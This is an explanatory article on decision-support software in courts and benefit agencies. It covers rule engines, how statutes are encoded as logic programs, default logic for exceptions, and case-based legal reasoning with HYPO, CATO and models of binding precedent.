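# Decision-support systems in courts and public administration: accuracy, transparency and the role of human judgement

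## What do decision-support systems in courts and agencies do?

A decision-support system is software that informs a judge's or official's decision without making it. Courts use such systems to calculate child support, to estimate whether a defendant will turn up for trial and to summarise case files. Public agencies use them to check who qualifies for a benefit, to search policy manuals and to draft rulings. The person who signs the decision normally remains responsible for it. Some agencies, however, have let software issue decisions that nobody examined first.

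*Learning When Not to Decide* (Afane, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) traces decision-support systems to the legal expert systems of the 1980s and 1990s, in which programmers wrote statutory rules into software as decision trees. Those programs could apply clear-cut tests, such as a minimum number of weeks worked, but failed on vague ones. This difference still explains much of what a given tool can and cannot do.

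### The four steps of a decision

Suppose a worker who has held a job for 30 weeks quits because her employer cuts her pay from $35 to $25 an hour, and she then claims unemployment benefit. The pay figures come from a test case by Afane and colleagues, in which the going local rate for the job was $32 to $38. The rest of the example is simplified, including the law, which here requires at least 20 weeks' employment and, for claimants who quit, "good cause" for quitting.

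The adjudicator, the official who decides this claim, must first find the facts. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process in the United States. The claimant explains how and why the job ended, the agency notifies the employer, and the employer may dispute the account. If the two versions differ, the adjudicator questions one side or both, and the exchange can take weeks. The adjudicator also has to notice when something the claimant mentions in passing, such as a worry about staffing or safety at work, might decide the case. Afane and colleagues blame fact-finding, more than any lack of processing capacity, for the collapse of American unemployment systems during the pandemic.

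The official must also interpret the rule by working out what "good cause" covers and whether a pay cut can amount to it. The next step is to apply the rule to the facts. Comparing 30 weeks with a minimum of 20 is simple arithmetic, but deciding whether this particular pay cut was "good cause" takes more than arithmetic. The last step is discretion, the freedom the law leaves a decision-maker to weigh relevant considerations. The simplified rule leaves none, since a worker who meets both conditions is entitled to the money.

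In practice the steps overlap. If "good cause" depends partly on whether the worker's colleagues took the same cut, an official who has not yet interpreted the rule will not know to ask about the colleagues.

### Open texture and discretion

Lawyers say that a term like "good cause" has open texture, meaning that no fixed list of conditions fully defines it. Agencies try to narrow such terms with internal guidance. In Colorado, as Afane and colleagues report, a worker who quits over a pay cut must show that the cut was unreasonable and that she objected to the new terms and did not accept them. To decide whether the cut was unreasonable, the adjudicator considers whether the employer singled her out or cut pay for everyone in her class, the state of the economy, the employer's finances, and whether workers in a similar position accepted the change. These factors help, but "unreasonable" is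 itself open-textured, so two adjudicators could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether a 29 percent cut was unreasonable.

Judges have discretion in sentencing, so two judges who agree on the facts and on the meaning of the statute can still lawfully pass different sentences. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal courts, notes that a judge passing sentence ordinarily considers just retribution and deterrence as well as the risk of a further crime.

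Whether a tool should try to make decisions more consistent depends partly on why they differ. When officials interpret "good cause" differently, at least some of them are probably misreading it, and a tool that makes their readings more consistent may correct mistakes. But judges can also differ within their discretion, and a tool that makes those decisions more consistent removes variation that the law permits.

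### Four kinds of tool

Most of the software now in use falls into one of four kinds, and each serves some steps better than others.

| Tool | Step it mainly serves | What it produces | Use in the pay-cut claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule engine | Applying the rule | A result computed from the facts entered | Checks 30 weeks against the 20-week minimum |
| Case-based system | Interpreting the rule, sometimes discretion | Decided cases that resemble the new one | Finds earlier claimants who quit over pay cuts, with the outcomes |
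| Risk score | Discretion | An estimate of what a person will do | None obvious: the claim turns on past events |
| Language-model assistant | Any step | Questions, summaries, passages of law, draft rulings | Drafts a question to the employer about other workers' pay |

Rule engines reach a conclusion by applying explicit if-then rules to the facts, a method called rule-based reasoning. California's child-support calculators are an example. The state's guideline is an algebraic formula complicated enough that courts rely on software to compute it. California Courts' *Rule 5.275. Standards for computer software to assist in determining support* (2026) requires certified software to come within 1 percent of the correct amount. Staff check this by working out test scenarios themselves and comparing their results with the software's.

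Programming a legal formula can still involve interpretation. For parents on low incomes, California's child support formula yields a range, and the statute presumes the lowest amount in it. According to *Certification, Review, and Use of Computer Software to Assist in Determining Support* (Judicial Council of California, 2026), an advisory committee's proposal, three calculators displayed the top of the range as the basic figure and two displayed the bottom. Parents with identical incomes could therefore see different basic figures, depending on which program their lawyer used.

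Systems that use case-based reasoning compare a new case with decided ones. This suits open-textured terms, whose meaning builds up through decisions, and can also inform discretion by showing a judge what colleagues have done. *Split-Up*, a catalogue entry by the UNESCO-backed research centre IRCAI, describes tools that present earlier sentences in similar cases so that judges can avoid extremes. Split-Up itself is an Australian program for dividing a couple's property on divorce, where the court weighs contributions, the length of the marriage and future needs. It is a hybrid system, which means that it combines two or more ways of reasoning, in this case rules and a neural network.

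A risk score is a number estimating how likely a person is to do something, such as miss a court date. A judge may weigh the score in deciding whether to release a defendant, but it does not settle any of the legal questions in the case.

Language models, AI systems trained on text that read and write ordinary language, are the least specialised of the four. The Colorado tool that Magesh and colleagues built helps adjudicators establish the facts. One component reads the claim and proposes topics to follow up, such as an accusation of sleeping on a night shift. The adjudicator chooses among the topics and adds instructions, and a second component drafts questions for the adjudicator to edit or delete. Before the tool, many adjudicators pasted questions from spreadsheets they kept themselves. Ohio's assistant helps adjudicators find the relevant rule. They had been working from a 470-page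 policy manual and two state codes, according to StateTech's *Ohio Uses Generative AI to Simplify Unemployment Policies, Improve Call Reviews* (2026). HMCTS (2026), the courts service in England and Wales, lists transcription, case summaries, search and anonymisation among the uses it is exploring.

### Advice, defaults and full automation

The same calculation can carry very different legal weight, and at its weakest it is only advice. Kentucky's pretrial staff assess defendants with the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which scores their risk of failing to appear in court or being rearrested while on bail. The Kentucky Court of Justice (2026) presents it as a tool to assist judges, who must still consider the factors listed in a state statute. A judge who disagrees with the score can decide otherwise.

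Some systems constrain judges more tightly by setting a default. In California child-support cases that involve the local support agency, the court must use the state's calculator. Under California's *Family Code section 4057*, the formula amount is presumed correct. A judge may depart from it only if the evidence shows that it would be "unjust or inappropriate" in the particular case, and must state the reasons in writing or on the record.

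The software's errors also spread further when its output is the default than when it is advice. After Congress changed federal tax law retroactively in 2025, the state agency did not update its calculator and submit it for retesting. Under the court rule, judges in agency cases could not use another program. In December 2025 the Judicial Council amended the rule, without the usual public comment, to let courts switch to another certified calculator and avoid inaccurate orders.

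A fully automated decision takes legal effect before any person examines it. Michigan's unemployment agency introduced software in 2013 to identify fraudulent claims, and the software falsely accused more than 20,000 people. Afane and colleagues stress that its designers had given it no way to recognise when evidence was too thin. It issued determinations anyway, and many people lost wages or tax refunds before the errors were discovered.

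Real systems do not always fit one of these levels. Nevada's employment department has bought a Google tool for appeals against decisions on unemployment benefit. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares a transcript of the hearing with relevant cases and law, then recommends a decision to an appeals referee, who checks it. The recommendation is formally advice, but it comes as a written ruling for the referee to sign. A referee who rejects it presumably has to write another, so in practice it may work more like a default.

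The phrase "human in the loop" is similarly ambiguous. Malmqvist and Barber (2026), in *Automating Document Intelligence in Statutory City Planning*, reserve it for designs in which the machine acts by itself and passes exceptions to a person. Their own system, on trial at four British planning authorities, suggests which personal details to remove from public documents, and an officer confirms each one before it is redacted. If an agency used the first design for benefit claims, every claim that the machine did not pass to a person would be a fully automated decision, even if staff were available to handle the exceptions.

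### Why institutions want these tools

Delay is the most visible reason for using these systems. Magesh and colleagues report that in 2017 injured veterans in the United States waited an average of five to seven years for the outcome of a disability appeal, and that an estimated 7 percent died waiting. During the pandemic, the share of unemployment payments made on time fell from 90 to 52 percent. Courts also face delays. Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026) reports that the British government announced AI tools for judges in June 2026 in response to record backlogs in the Crown Court, which tries serious crime.

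Inconsistency is another reason for using decision-support systems. Magesh and colleagues use the phrase "benefits roulette" for benefits systems in which the outcome may depend more on the adjudicator than on the facts, and they cite an estimate that 44 percent of food stamp denials are wrong. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point to studies of asylum and immigration cases that found extreme variation between judges, even where courts assigned the cases at random. Nevada gave consistency as a reason for its appeals tool in a statement published by NASCIO (2025), the association of state technology chiefs. However, consistency is useful only if the decisions are right, and a faulty program applies the same mistake to everyone.

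It is harder to assess whether these systems save money. Nevada's tool costs $2.6 million. Officials told The Nevada Independent (*Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*) that it can produce a ruling in five minutes, while a referee working alone needs between ten minutes and several hours. Human review then adds 10 to 30 minutes. On those figures, a ruling takes 15 to 35 minutes in all, which saves a lot of time on complicated appeals but may lose some on simple ones.

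An agency can order its staff to use a decision-support tool and check whether they did, which would be awkward to do with judges. Judges are independent, and nobody in government may direct the result of a case. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, issued for England and Wales in October 2026, therefore commits judges to AI that supports their decisions without replacing them, and makes judicial independence a condition of any use. Agency adjudicators work under instruction from their agency, which writes the guidance, and federal and state quality teams audit a random sample of decisions every quarter.

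American agencies also decide more cases each year than all the federal courts combined, so even a small error rate in an agency tool affects many people. Judges and officials must both explain their decisions, but judges usually do so in public and in more detail. An agency's reasons may be examined closely only in an audit or on appeal, and an appeal can be slow. Pradhan, Liss and Wells (2026), in *Deloitte-run systems denied Medicaid to disabled people*, describe a former bank manager in Michigan whom the state wrongly refused health cover in 2025 because of an error in its benefits system. It took her months to get the refusal reversed, and she wanted to give up several times.

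### Three questions about any tool

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that people debating these systems often treat as one: whether the tool predicts well, whether it predicts better than a person, and whether a person decides better with it than without it. They framed the questions for risk scores, but they also fit a tool that applies rules if "predict" becomes "apply the law".

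In their notation, slightly simplified, Y is what actually happens, for instance whether a released defendant returns to court, M is the tool's prediction, and H is the judge's own. The first question is how close M is to Y. The second is whether M is closer to Y than H is. Either could be closer, because the tool uses only recorded facts such as age and criminal history, while the judge also sees unrecorded things, some informative and some noise. The third question compares decisions rather than predictions, specifically those judges make alone and those they make after seeing M.

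A score can have predictive power without predicting better than the judges who use it. Even a score that predicts better than they do may not improve their decisions, because they may ignore it or depart from it in the wrong cases.

A buyer can easily stop at the first question, as Nevada's contract shows. It requires the tool to reach decisions that state workers judge correct nine times out of ten. To answer the second question, the state would need to know how often its referees decide the same appeals correctly unaided. To answer the third, it would have to compare rulings that referees make with and without a draft in front of them. Correctness is also hard to establish in these appeals. A court can observe whether a defendant appears, but no later event reveals whether a pay cut was good cause for quitting, so Nevada has to judge the tool by the opinion of other officials.

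## How is a statute turned into a program?

A rule engine can apply a statute only after someone has rewritten it as explicit if-then rules. The coder has to choose the relevant provisions, list the facts they depend on, write the rules, decide how exceptions override them, test the program on cases with known answers, and revise it when the law changes. Most of these steps require legal judgement as well as programming.

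### From text to rules

Picking the provisions to encode can be hard because they may be spread across several texts. Korean law gives small and medium-sized firms advantages in tax, finance and public procurement. According to *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026), a coder needs at least five provisions to work out whether a firm had that status on a given day in 2017. They are spread over an act, a decree, the decree's annexes and the "addenda", clauses at the foot of an amending law that govern the change from old rules to new. One addendum let firms that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018, even if they exceeded the new size limits. This exception is not in the main text of the statute, so a coder who encoded only that text would misclassify those firms.

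The list of facts may have to include some that the statute doesn't mention. *færdXel* (Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup, 2024) describes an expert system for Danish traffic law. One provision requires road users to follow the instructions on traffic signs. A word-for-word encoding would make a driver guilty of disobeying a sign on some other road. Cruz-Filipe and Vistrup consulted a standard legal reference work and added the condition that the driver and the sign are on the same road. They then added another, that everything happens at the same time. The provision also covers instructions given by "a similar method", so their rule includes the condition "similar to a sign", which somebody still has to judge.

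The earlier unemployment claim, by the worker who quit over a pay cut after 30 weeks, is short enough to write out. The third rule below is based on Colorado's guidance on pay cuts.

```
RULE 1   The claimant is eligible
         if the claimant worked at least 20 weeks
         and the claimant did not quit.

RULE 2   The claimant is eligible
         if the claimant worked at least 20 weeks
         and the claimant quit
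         and the claimant had good cause for quitting.

RULE 3   The claimant had good cause for quitting
         if the employer cut the claimant's pay
         and the cut was unreasonable
         and the claimant objected to the new terms
         and the claimant did not accept them.
```

A full version would need more rules like Rule 3 for other kinds of good cause, such as dangerous work. Even the simplest condition involves a choice that is easy to miss. If the program counts weeks from the first day of the job to the last, it includes weeks of unpaid leave, and the simplified law does not specify whether those weeks count.

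### Running the rules backwards

A program can use these rules by starting from the conclusion and working back to the facts, a method called backward chaining. The goal is "the claimant is eligible". Rules 1 and 2 both lead to it. The program starts with Rule 1 and treats each of its conditions as a new goal. No rule determines how long anyone worked, so the program prompts the claimant for that figure. She enters 30, and the condition holds. If she had entered 12, both rules would have failed and the interview would have ended.

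The next question is whether she quit. She did, so Rule 1 does not apply. The only remaining condition in Rule 2 is good cause, which Rule 3 breaks down into questions about the pay cut, her objection and whether she accepted the new terms. The program then reaches the condition "the cut was unreasonable", which no rule defines.

The coder now has several options. The program can answer that she is eligible if the cut was unreasonable, or it can refer that question to an adjudicator and treat the reply as a fact. The coder can also add a rule of thumb, for instance that any cut above 25 percent is unreasonable. The program would then decide this claim in her favour, since her pay fell by 29 percent. But the rule of thumb ignores the circumstances that adjudicators should weigh under Colorado's guidance, such as the employer's finances. A different kind of program could compare her cut with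 those in earlier decisions.

Bae's German data illustrate the risk of such shortcuts. German hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain operations each year to keep offering them, and insurers decide whether there are "justified substantial doubts" that a hospital will reach that threshold. Among hospital sites below the threshold, the share still entitled to perform the operations rose from 34 to 64 percent across four years of decisions. A program that checked only the threshold would have wrongly rejected these entitled sites, which by the end of the period were the majority of those below it.

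### The British Nationality Act program

*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the best-known early attempt to encode a whole statute. The group, at Imperial College London, used Prolog, a language in which programs consist largely of if-then rules. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student, translated about 50 of the Act's 73 pages without help from a legal expert. The team estimated the complete Act at about 500 rules. They ran only about 150 of them, covering how people acquire citizenship, on a microcomputer with 128 kilobytes of memory.

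The program used backward chaining. In the published example, a user asks whether Peter was a British citizen on 16 January 1984. The program prompts for Peter's date and place of birth, then for his father's name and history, and concludes that Peter is a citizen under section 1(1). At any point the user can type "why" to see which rule prompted a question, or "how" to see the chain of rules behind an answer.

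Writing the rules took trial and error. Sadri's first rules recorded only whether a person was a citizen. But section 1(3) applies to people who are not citizens under the two preceding subsections, so the rules also had to record the section under which each person qualified, and the date. Under a later provision of the Act, a child born outside marriage can become legitimate when the parents marry. Since a man counted as the father only of his legitimate children, "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z" in every rule that mentioned parents. The team found that once there were hundreds of rules, whether a change was easy depended largely on luck.

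For vague phrases such as "good character", the program assumed the condition was met and included that assumption in its answer. Where the Act gave a minister discretion, the team wrote one rule for the ordinary case and another that applied only if the minister decided it should. They found less ambiguity than they had expected, but at least one apparent gap. The Act presumed that an abandoned newborn was a citizen, but had no provision for cases where the parents later turned up and neither of them qualified.

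The lawyer and computer scientist Philip Leith attacked the project in the 1980s and returned to it in *The Rise and Fall of the Legal Expert System* (Leith, 2010). Leith's main objection is that the law is more than its rules, because judges interpret legislation in a social setting that the formalism leaves out. Leith argues that lawyers welcomed these systems because their training had taught them to see law as a set of rules. Leith adds that the legal expert systems of the period went mostly unused and were "generally not much different from a list of boxes to tick".

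Sergot and colleagues claimed less than Leith's criticism suggests. They wrote that they had not tackled legal reasoning in general and had never meant to build a fully working system. Leith's argument applies more strongly to the funders and followers who expected software to replace legal advice. A list of boxes can also be useful. Californian courts depend on a child-support calculator that is little more than that. The project's testing is a weaker point. The team tried the program on only a limited number of real and invented cases and compared none of the results with official decisions, so nobody knows how accurate it was.

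### Why exceptions need priorities

Statutes usually state a general rule and then list exceptions, sometimes with exceptions to those. Rules 1 and 2 above handle this by building the exception into their conditions. In a long statute, this means every general rule must include the details of its exceptions, and an amendment to one exception can force the coder to rewrite many rules.

Sergot and colleagues mostly used a shortcut called negation as failure, in which the program treats a statement as false if it cannot show that the statement is true. This works well for ordinary exceptions, since a person normally falls outside an exception unless someone shows otherwise. It failed for abandoned babies, because the Act presumes that such a baby has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". When nothing is known about the parents, the program cannot show that either of them qualifies,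 so it concludes that neither does and denies the baby citizenship, which is the opposite of what the Act is meant to do. The team avoided this by having the program ask the user some of the questions.

Lawsky (2017), in *A Logic for Statutes*, proposed a more general solution. In ordinary logic, a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows however many facts one adds. Legal conclusions are often defeasible, meaning that a new fact can overturn them. Lawsky therefore recommends default logic, in which each rule holds only provisionally and the rules have an order of priority. US tax law on interest has this layered structure. Interest is deductible, personal interest is not, but interest on a qualifying home loan is. The benefit rule can take the same form:

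```
A (weakest)     worked at least 20 weeks  →  eligible
B (stronger)    quit  →  not eligible
C (strongest)   worked at least 20 weeks, and quit
                with good cause  →  eligible
```

The program starts from the established facts and goes through the rules from strongest to weakest. It accepts each rule unless that rule contradicts what it has already accepted. Suppose the facts are that the claimant worked for 30 weeks and quit. Rule C has no effect yet, because nobody has established good cause. Rule B makes her ineligible, and the program discards Rule A because it contradicts Rule B. If an adjudicator then finds good cause, the program starts again. Rule C now makes her eligible, so the program discards Rule B.

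Without priorities, Rules A and B would make the same worker both eligible and ineligible. Ordinary logic would then allow any conclusion, because every statement follows from a contradiction. The order of priority also places the burden of proof on the claimant, because she loses unless someone establishes good cause. Colorado's guidance puts the burden on her too, but a coder could do so by accident when a statute does not.

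Default logic can represent an exception such as "unless she had good cause", but it does not settle what "good cause" means. In *Rules vs. Standards* (2018), a review published by Jotwell, Alice Abreu and Richard Greenstein object that Lawsky's method starts only after someone has resolved the ambiguities, which they consider the core of interpretation. They argue that many tax provisions are really standards that depend on all the circumstances. No ordering of rules will determine whether a fan who catches a record-breaking baseball has received income. Lawsky limits the claim to reasoning after the terms have a settled meaning, so the two positions are compatible.

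### Testing and updating the program

Coders normally test a program on cases whose answers they already know. Bae cites Mlang, software that runs the French income-tax rules and passed all 476 usable tests that the tax administration's lawyers had written for 2018. Few coders have such a collection. Often someone on the project reads the law and writes the expected answers, so the same misreading can appear in both the program and the tests.

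Bae therefore compared a hand-written encoding of the Korean rules with 10,901 annual statements in which listed companies disclosed their status. The program agreed with 83 to 86 percent of the statements when it omitted the 2014 addendum, and with 89 or 90 percent when it included the addendum. The companies may have made mistakes, so the remaining disagreements are not necessarily the program's errors. Bae also used the statements to examine a disputed question, whether firms that lost the addendum's protection in 2018 could then claim a further three-year grace period. Bae had read the law as denying it. In the 189 cases where the two readings gave different results, the disclosures matched Bae's reading 130 times, which favours it but does not settle the question.

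A correct program can also become wrong without being edited, as California's child-support calculator did when Congress changed the tax law. In Bae's comparison data on US income tax, applying the previous year's law changed the tax by at least 1 percent on half of the returns. Always loading the newest document can also cause errors. The US tax authority issues each year's amounts in the preceding autumn, so a coder who took the latest figures in December would apply next year's law to this year's income.

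### Tools in use

Oracle Policy Automation, which Oracle renamed Intelligent Advisor around 2019, lets non-programmers write rules in Word and Excel. The software generates the negative and question forms of a statement such as "the claimant quit", and it builds an interview from the questions. A yes-or-no item can also have the value "uncertain", which suits a condition like "the cut was unreasonable".

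Lee (2020), in *Intelligent Advisor Best Practice Guide for Policy Modelers*, insists above all on keeping rules that merely organise the interview out of rules that decide the outcome. Lee's example of the mistake is an eligibility rule that includes collecting the person's full name. An agency may need the name, but it has no bearing on whether the person qualifies.

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal offers the public a guided questionnaire called the Solution Explorer. It gives people legal information and template letters for disputes such as small claims before they file anything.

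Catala is a programming language designed for legislation, with built-in support for general rules and exceptions. *Catala* (2021) describes a program that performs the whole French family-benefit calculation in about 1,500 lines, including the text of the law. Catala's developers compared this program with OpenFisca, an existing open-source one, and found a discrepancy. Bae reports that OpenFisca had left out a rule, while the Catala version matched the official simulator. The French public finance administration has since used Catala to code parts of its tax law, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026).

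Both tools usually start from a finished statute. Advocates of "rules as code" want governments to produce an official machine-readable version themselves, ideally while they are still drafting the text. *Law at the Speed of AI* dates the practice to New Zealand's Better Rules programme in 2018. Denmark has required new legislation to be "digital-ready" since the same year. In 2020 New South Wales turned its community gaming regulation into code, which the state's consumer agency used to build a compliance tool. Most of this work is still at the pilot stage in 2026 and focuses on prescriptive rules, such as those for benefit eligibility and tax.

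### When several coders encode the same law

Coders working independently can turn the same statute into different programs, which suggests that a statute may not have one correct encoding. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) describes an experiment in which three experienced coders encoded the same provisions of the Australian Copyright Act, at first independently. Bae, summarising what appears to be the same experiment, writes that the coders diverged unless they agreed on key terms beforehand.

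Even in the second phase, they did not write the same rules. Their terms matched exactly in 30 to 56 percent of comparisons and in meaning in 85 percent. Their rules matched exactly in only 10 to 30 percent and in meaning in 26 to 53 percent. This was one small experiment, and differently written rules can still decide every case alike, so the figures do not show how often a person would have received a different answer.

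In *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, Vernie and Grabmair (2026) had nine language models each turn ten provisions of EU law into a tree of yes-or-no conditions, then compared the outcomes the trees produced. A solver, a program that searches through logical combinations, listed the combinations of facts on which two trees gave different results. Another language model wrote up a selection of these as short scenarios for a lawyer to read. Trees with nearly the same structure still disagreed on many cases. The models split evenly on whether the EU's AI Act prohibits a system that sorts people by race from biometric data for law enforcement. Legal commentators are also divided on this point, so at least some of the disagreement comes from the law itself.

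Language models have made drafting such rules far easier. In 2017 Pertierra, Lawsky and colleagues tried the language-analysis software of the time on the US tax code in *Towards Formalizing Statute Law as Default Logic through Automatic Semantic Parsing*. One program crashed on 1,117 of 4,701 definitions, and neither of the two programs they used could correctly analyse one of the shortest sentences in the section on interest. They ended up writing the default rules by hand. Today's models readily produce rules that run, and the difficulty now is checking whether those rules are right.

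Bae had four language models write rules for the Korean test from different selections of the law. No method of selecting provisions worked better across all four models. Three of the models did clearly better with the provisions Bae's method selected when their results were compared with Bae's own encoding, but the advantage was smaller when they were compared with the companies' disclosures. Part of that difference comes from the design of the comparison, but it still suggests that scoring models on agreement with the tester's reading of the law can overstate their legal ability.

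A model's encoding can also be used to check officials' work. In *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2026) had a language model encode the rules of CalFresh, California's food-assistance programme, and used a solver to test the explanations that agencies had given in 50 disputed cases. The solver found explanations that looked reasonable to a human reader but violated the statutory requirements, and it could identify the clause they violated. A failed check means that the stated reason does not justify the decision, but the decision may still be right. The check also depends on how accurately the model encoded the rules.

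### Who chooses the interpretation?

The most serious objection to encoding law is that the coder settles questions no legislature or court has decided. Lawsky (2026), in *Limiting Inconsistencies in Legal Languages*, examines a US tax rule on profits from selling a home, and Marks (2026), in *SSRN Review & Roundup*, sets out the problem. A married couple can normally exclude up to $500,000 of profit from tax. Couples who don't meet the joint conditions can exclude the sum of what each spouse could exclude alone, up to $250,000 each. People who have to sell early for certain reasons get a reduced limit, but the statute does not make clear whether the reduction applies to each spouse's limit or to the couple's.

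Suppose one spouse qualifies for the full limit and the other for half. Reducing each spouse's limit separately gives $250,000 plus $125,000, or $375,000, while halving the joint limit gives $250,000. The usual tie-breakers, such as preferring the later or more specific provision, don't help because Congress enacted all the provisions at once and at the same level of detail. A program has to produce one number, so someone must choose between the two calculations.

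Here the Treasury and the tax authority chose the separate calculation in their publications and worksheets, and a coder can follow them. Lawsky argues that where no authority has chosen, the coder should not choose either, and the program should flag the conflict. Catala can flag the conflict and set out the alternatives.

Supporters of encoding can reply that every adjudicator who applies an unclear rule also picks an interpretation, usually without telling anyone, whereas published code exposes the choice to criticism. Some evidence supports this. The developers of Catala found the missing rule in OpenFisca because they could read its code, and Vernie and Grabmair's scenarios give lawyers a way to examine an encoding without reading code.

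But a misreading of the law can persist even after it is made public. The tax authority's reading of the home-sale rule is public, yet Marks notes that it usually favours taxpayers, so hardly anyone has the legal standing to challenge it. A program also repeats a misreading in every case, as in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which raised debts against welfare recipients using an unlawful method of averaging income. Publication therefore seems a necessary safeguard for encoded law, but a weak one unless an official also has the duty to answer objections and change the code.

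Denmark goes further with a policy of asking legislators to write rules that a program can apply, which leaves the choice of interpretation to them rather than to the coder. This works well for a requirement such as a minimum number of weeks, but would be less attractive for "good cause". A legislature could leave the coder nothing to interpret by defining an unreasonable pay cut as one above 25 percent, but a worker whose employer singled her out for a 24 percent cut would then have no claim.

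## How can a computer reason from earlier cases?

An agency can judge whether a pay cut is unreasonable by comparing it with cuts in earlier decisions, without defining "unreasonable" in advance. *Case-Based Reasoning* (Aamodt and Plaza, 1994) divides this kind of reasoning into four steps. A program retrieves the most similar past case, reuses its solution, revises that solution if it fails, and retains the result for later use.

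For the worker who quit over a pay cut, a program would retrieve earlier claims of the same kind and propose the outcome of the closest one. Other programs might have to adapt the earlier outcome. A sentencing program, for example, could start from the sentence in a similar case and shorten it because the new offender stole less. The adjudicator would accept or correct the proposal, and the program would store the final decision as a new case.

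Revision works less well in law than in medicine, one of Aamodt and Plaza's examples. A doctor who reuses an earlier patient's treatment can see whether the new patient recovers. An adjudicator gets no such feedback, so a wrong decision usually stays in the collection of cases unless somebody appeals.

Retrieval is also harder because cases that look nothing alike can raise the same legal point. Bench-Capon's *HYPO'S Legacy* cites a line of cases in which courts treated a scaffold, an elevator, a bottle of aerated water and a coffee urn as relevantly similar to a car, because each had a hidden danger. A search for matching words would not have connected these cases.

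### HYPO and CATO

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland built HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s, and Bench-Capon considers it the most influential project in the field. It deals with American trade secret disputes, in which a company accuses a rival of misusing confidential information. HYPO compares cases along "dimensions", legally relevant aspects that can strengthen or weaken one side's case. One dimension is the number of outsiders to whom the company revealed its secret, since its claim weakens as that number grows. The full system had 13 dimensions and 33 cases, far too few cases for statistical prediction.

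Ashley and Rissland (1987), in *Compare and Contrast, A Test of Expertise*, show the program at work on a real dispute. Crown Industries made power packs for automatic doors and accused a competitor, Kawneer, of copying them. HYPO produced an argument in three turns:

1. For Kawneer, it cited *Midland-Ross*, which the complaining company lost after disclosing its secrets to outsiders.
2. For Crown, it distinguished *Midland-Ross*, meaning that it pointed to a difference that justifies another result. The company in that case had told 100 outsiders, and Crown had told only seven. HYPO added a counterexample, *Data General*, in which the company won despite telling 6,000.
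3. For Kawneer, it distinguished *Data General*, because the outsiders there had agreed to keep the secret and Crown's had not.

HYPO then varied the facts. If Crown's outsiders had also promised secrecy, *Data General* would have become the closest precedent and the argument would have shifted in Crown's favour. The judge in the real dispute relied on *Midland-Ross* too, though a single match is weak evidence that the program's arguments resemble those of lawyers. HYPO gave no verdict because Ashley and Rissland thought such disputes seldom have one right answer and wanted the strongest argument for each side.

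Ashley and Vincent Aleven later built CATO to teach law students how to distinguish cases. CATO replaced dimensions with factors, which are recurring fact patterns that favour one side. For example, "the defendant used deception" favours the plaintiff, and "the plaintiff took no security measures" favours the defendant. CATO described each of its 148 cases by listing which of 26 factors were present.

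Such lists show students which differences are worth raising. If the plaintiff cites a precedent, the defendant can point to a factor favoring the plaintiff that appears only in the precedent, or to a factor favoring the defendant that appears only in the new case. Any other difference makes the new case stronger for the plaintiff, so the defendant should not raise it.

CATO also taught students to play down a distinction by grouping factors under broader issues. If the defendant in the precedent used deception and the new defendant used invasive techniques, the plaintiff can reply that both are questionable ways of getting information. CABARET, another descendant of HYPO, used cases to interpret the terms of a tax statute.

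### When does a precedent bind?

HYPO and CATO generate arguments but do not establish which side must win. The philosopher John Horty used their factors to build a test of whether an earlier decision leaves a later court any choice. In *Constraint and Freedom in the Common Law*, Horty argues that a court deciding a case ranks the winner's reasons above the loser's, and that later courts must respect this ranking. He argues against the view that courts make and modify rules.

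Rotolo, Di Florio and Governatori (2026), in *Rule-based Deontic Case-based Reasoning*, restate the account formally. A precedent consists of its factors, its outcome and its reason, which is the set of the winner's factors that the judge considered sufficient. It binds a new case if two conditions hold:

- The new case has every factor in the precedent's reason.
- The new case has no factor for the losing side that the precedent lacked.

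Let R be the set of factors that make up the precedent's reason, L the factors that favoured the losing side in the precedent, and N the factors in the new case. The precedent binds if R ⊆ N and every factor in N that favours the losing side is also in L.

The pay-cut claim shows how this works. Assume the worker objected to the new terms and did not accept them, so "good cause" now depends on whether the cut was unreasonable. Her new pay is below the local rate. Suppose also that her employer is losing money. The two invented precedents below come from a court whose decisions bind the adjudicator.

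| | Pay-cut claim | Welder's case | Driver's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factors for the worker | Cut above 25 percent; new pay below local rate | Cut above 25 percent; new pay below local rate; employer singled the worker out | Cut above 25 percent |
| Factors for the employer | Employer losing money | Employer losing money; three months' notice | Employer losing money |
| Outcome | Open | Good cause | No good cause |
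| Court's reason | | Cut above 25 percent and new pay below local rate | Employer losing money |

The welder's case binds the adjudicator. The new claim has both factors the court gave as its reason, a large pay cut and pay below the local rate. The only factor for the employer, its losses, was also present in the welder's case. To reject the claim, the adjudicator would have to rank the losses above those two factors together. The court ranked them the other way round, even though the welder's employer had also given three months' notice.

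The employer had singled out the welder, but nobody singled out the new claimant. This difference does not matter under Horty's test, because the court did not rely on the singling out in the welder's case. Horty also describes a stricter version, the result model, which treats all the factors that favoured the winner as the reason for the decision. Under that model, the welder's case would not bind, because the new claim lacks one of those factors.

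The court's reason in the driver's case applies here too, so that case appears to favour the employer. The adjudicator can distinguish it, however, because this claimant's new pay is below the local rate and the driver's was not. The two precedents are therefore compatible, since an employer's losses outweigh a large pay cut unless the cut also leaves the worker paid below the local rate.

Suppose the claimant's colleagues had all accepted the same cut. This factor favours the employer and was absent from the welder's case, so the adjudicator would be free to decide either way. But a decision to reject the claim would have to include the colleagues' acceptance in its reason, because the welder's case already established that the employer's losses alone are not enough. If a court later made the same decision, it would narrow the reach of the welder's case in future claims. Courts can develop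 the meaning of "unreasonable" in this way without defining it.

### When precedents conflict

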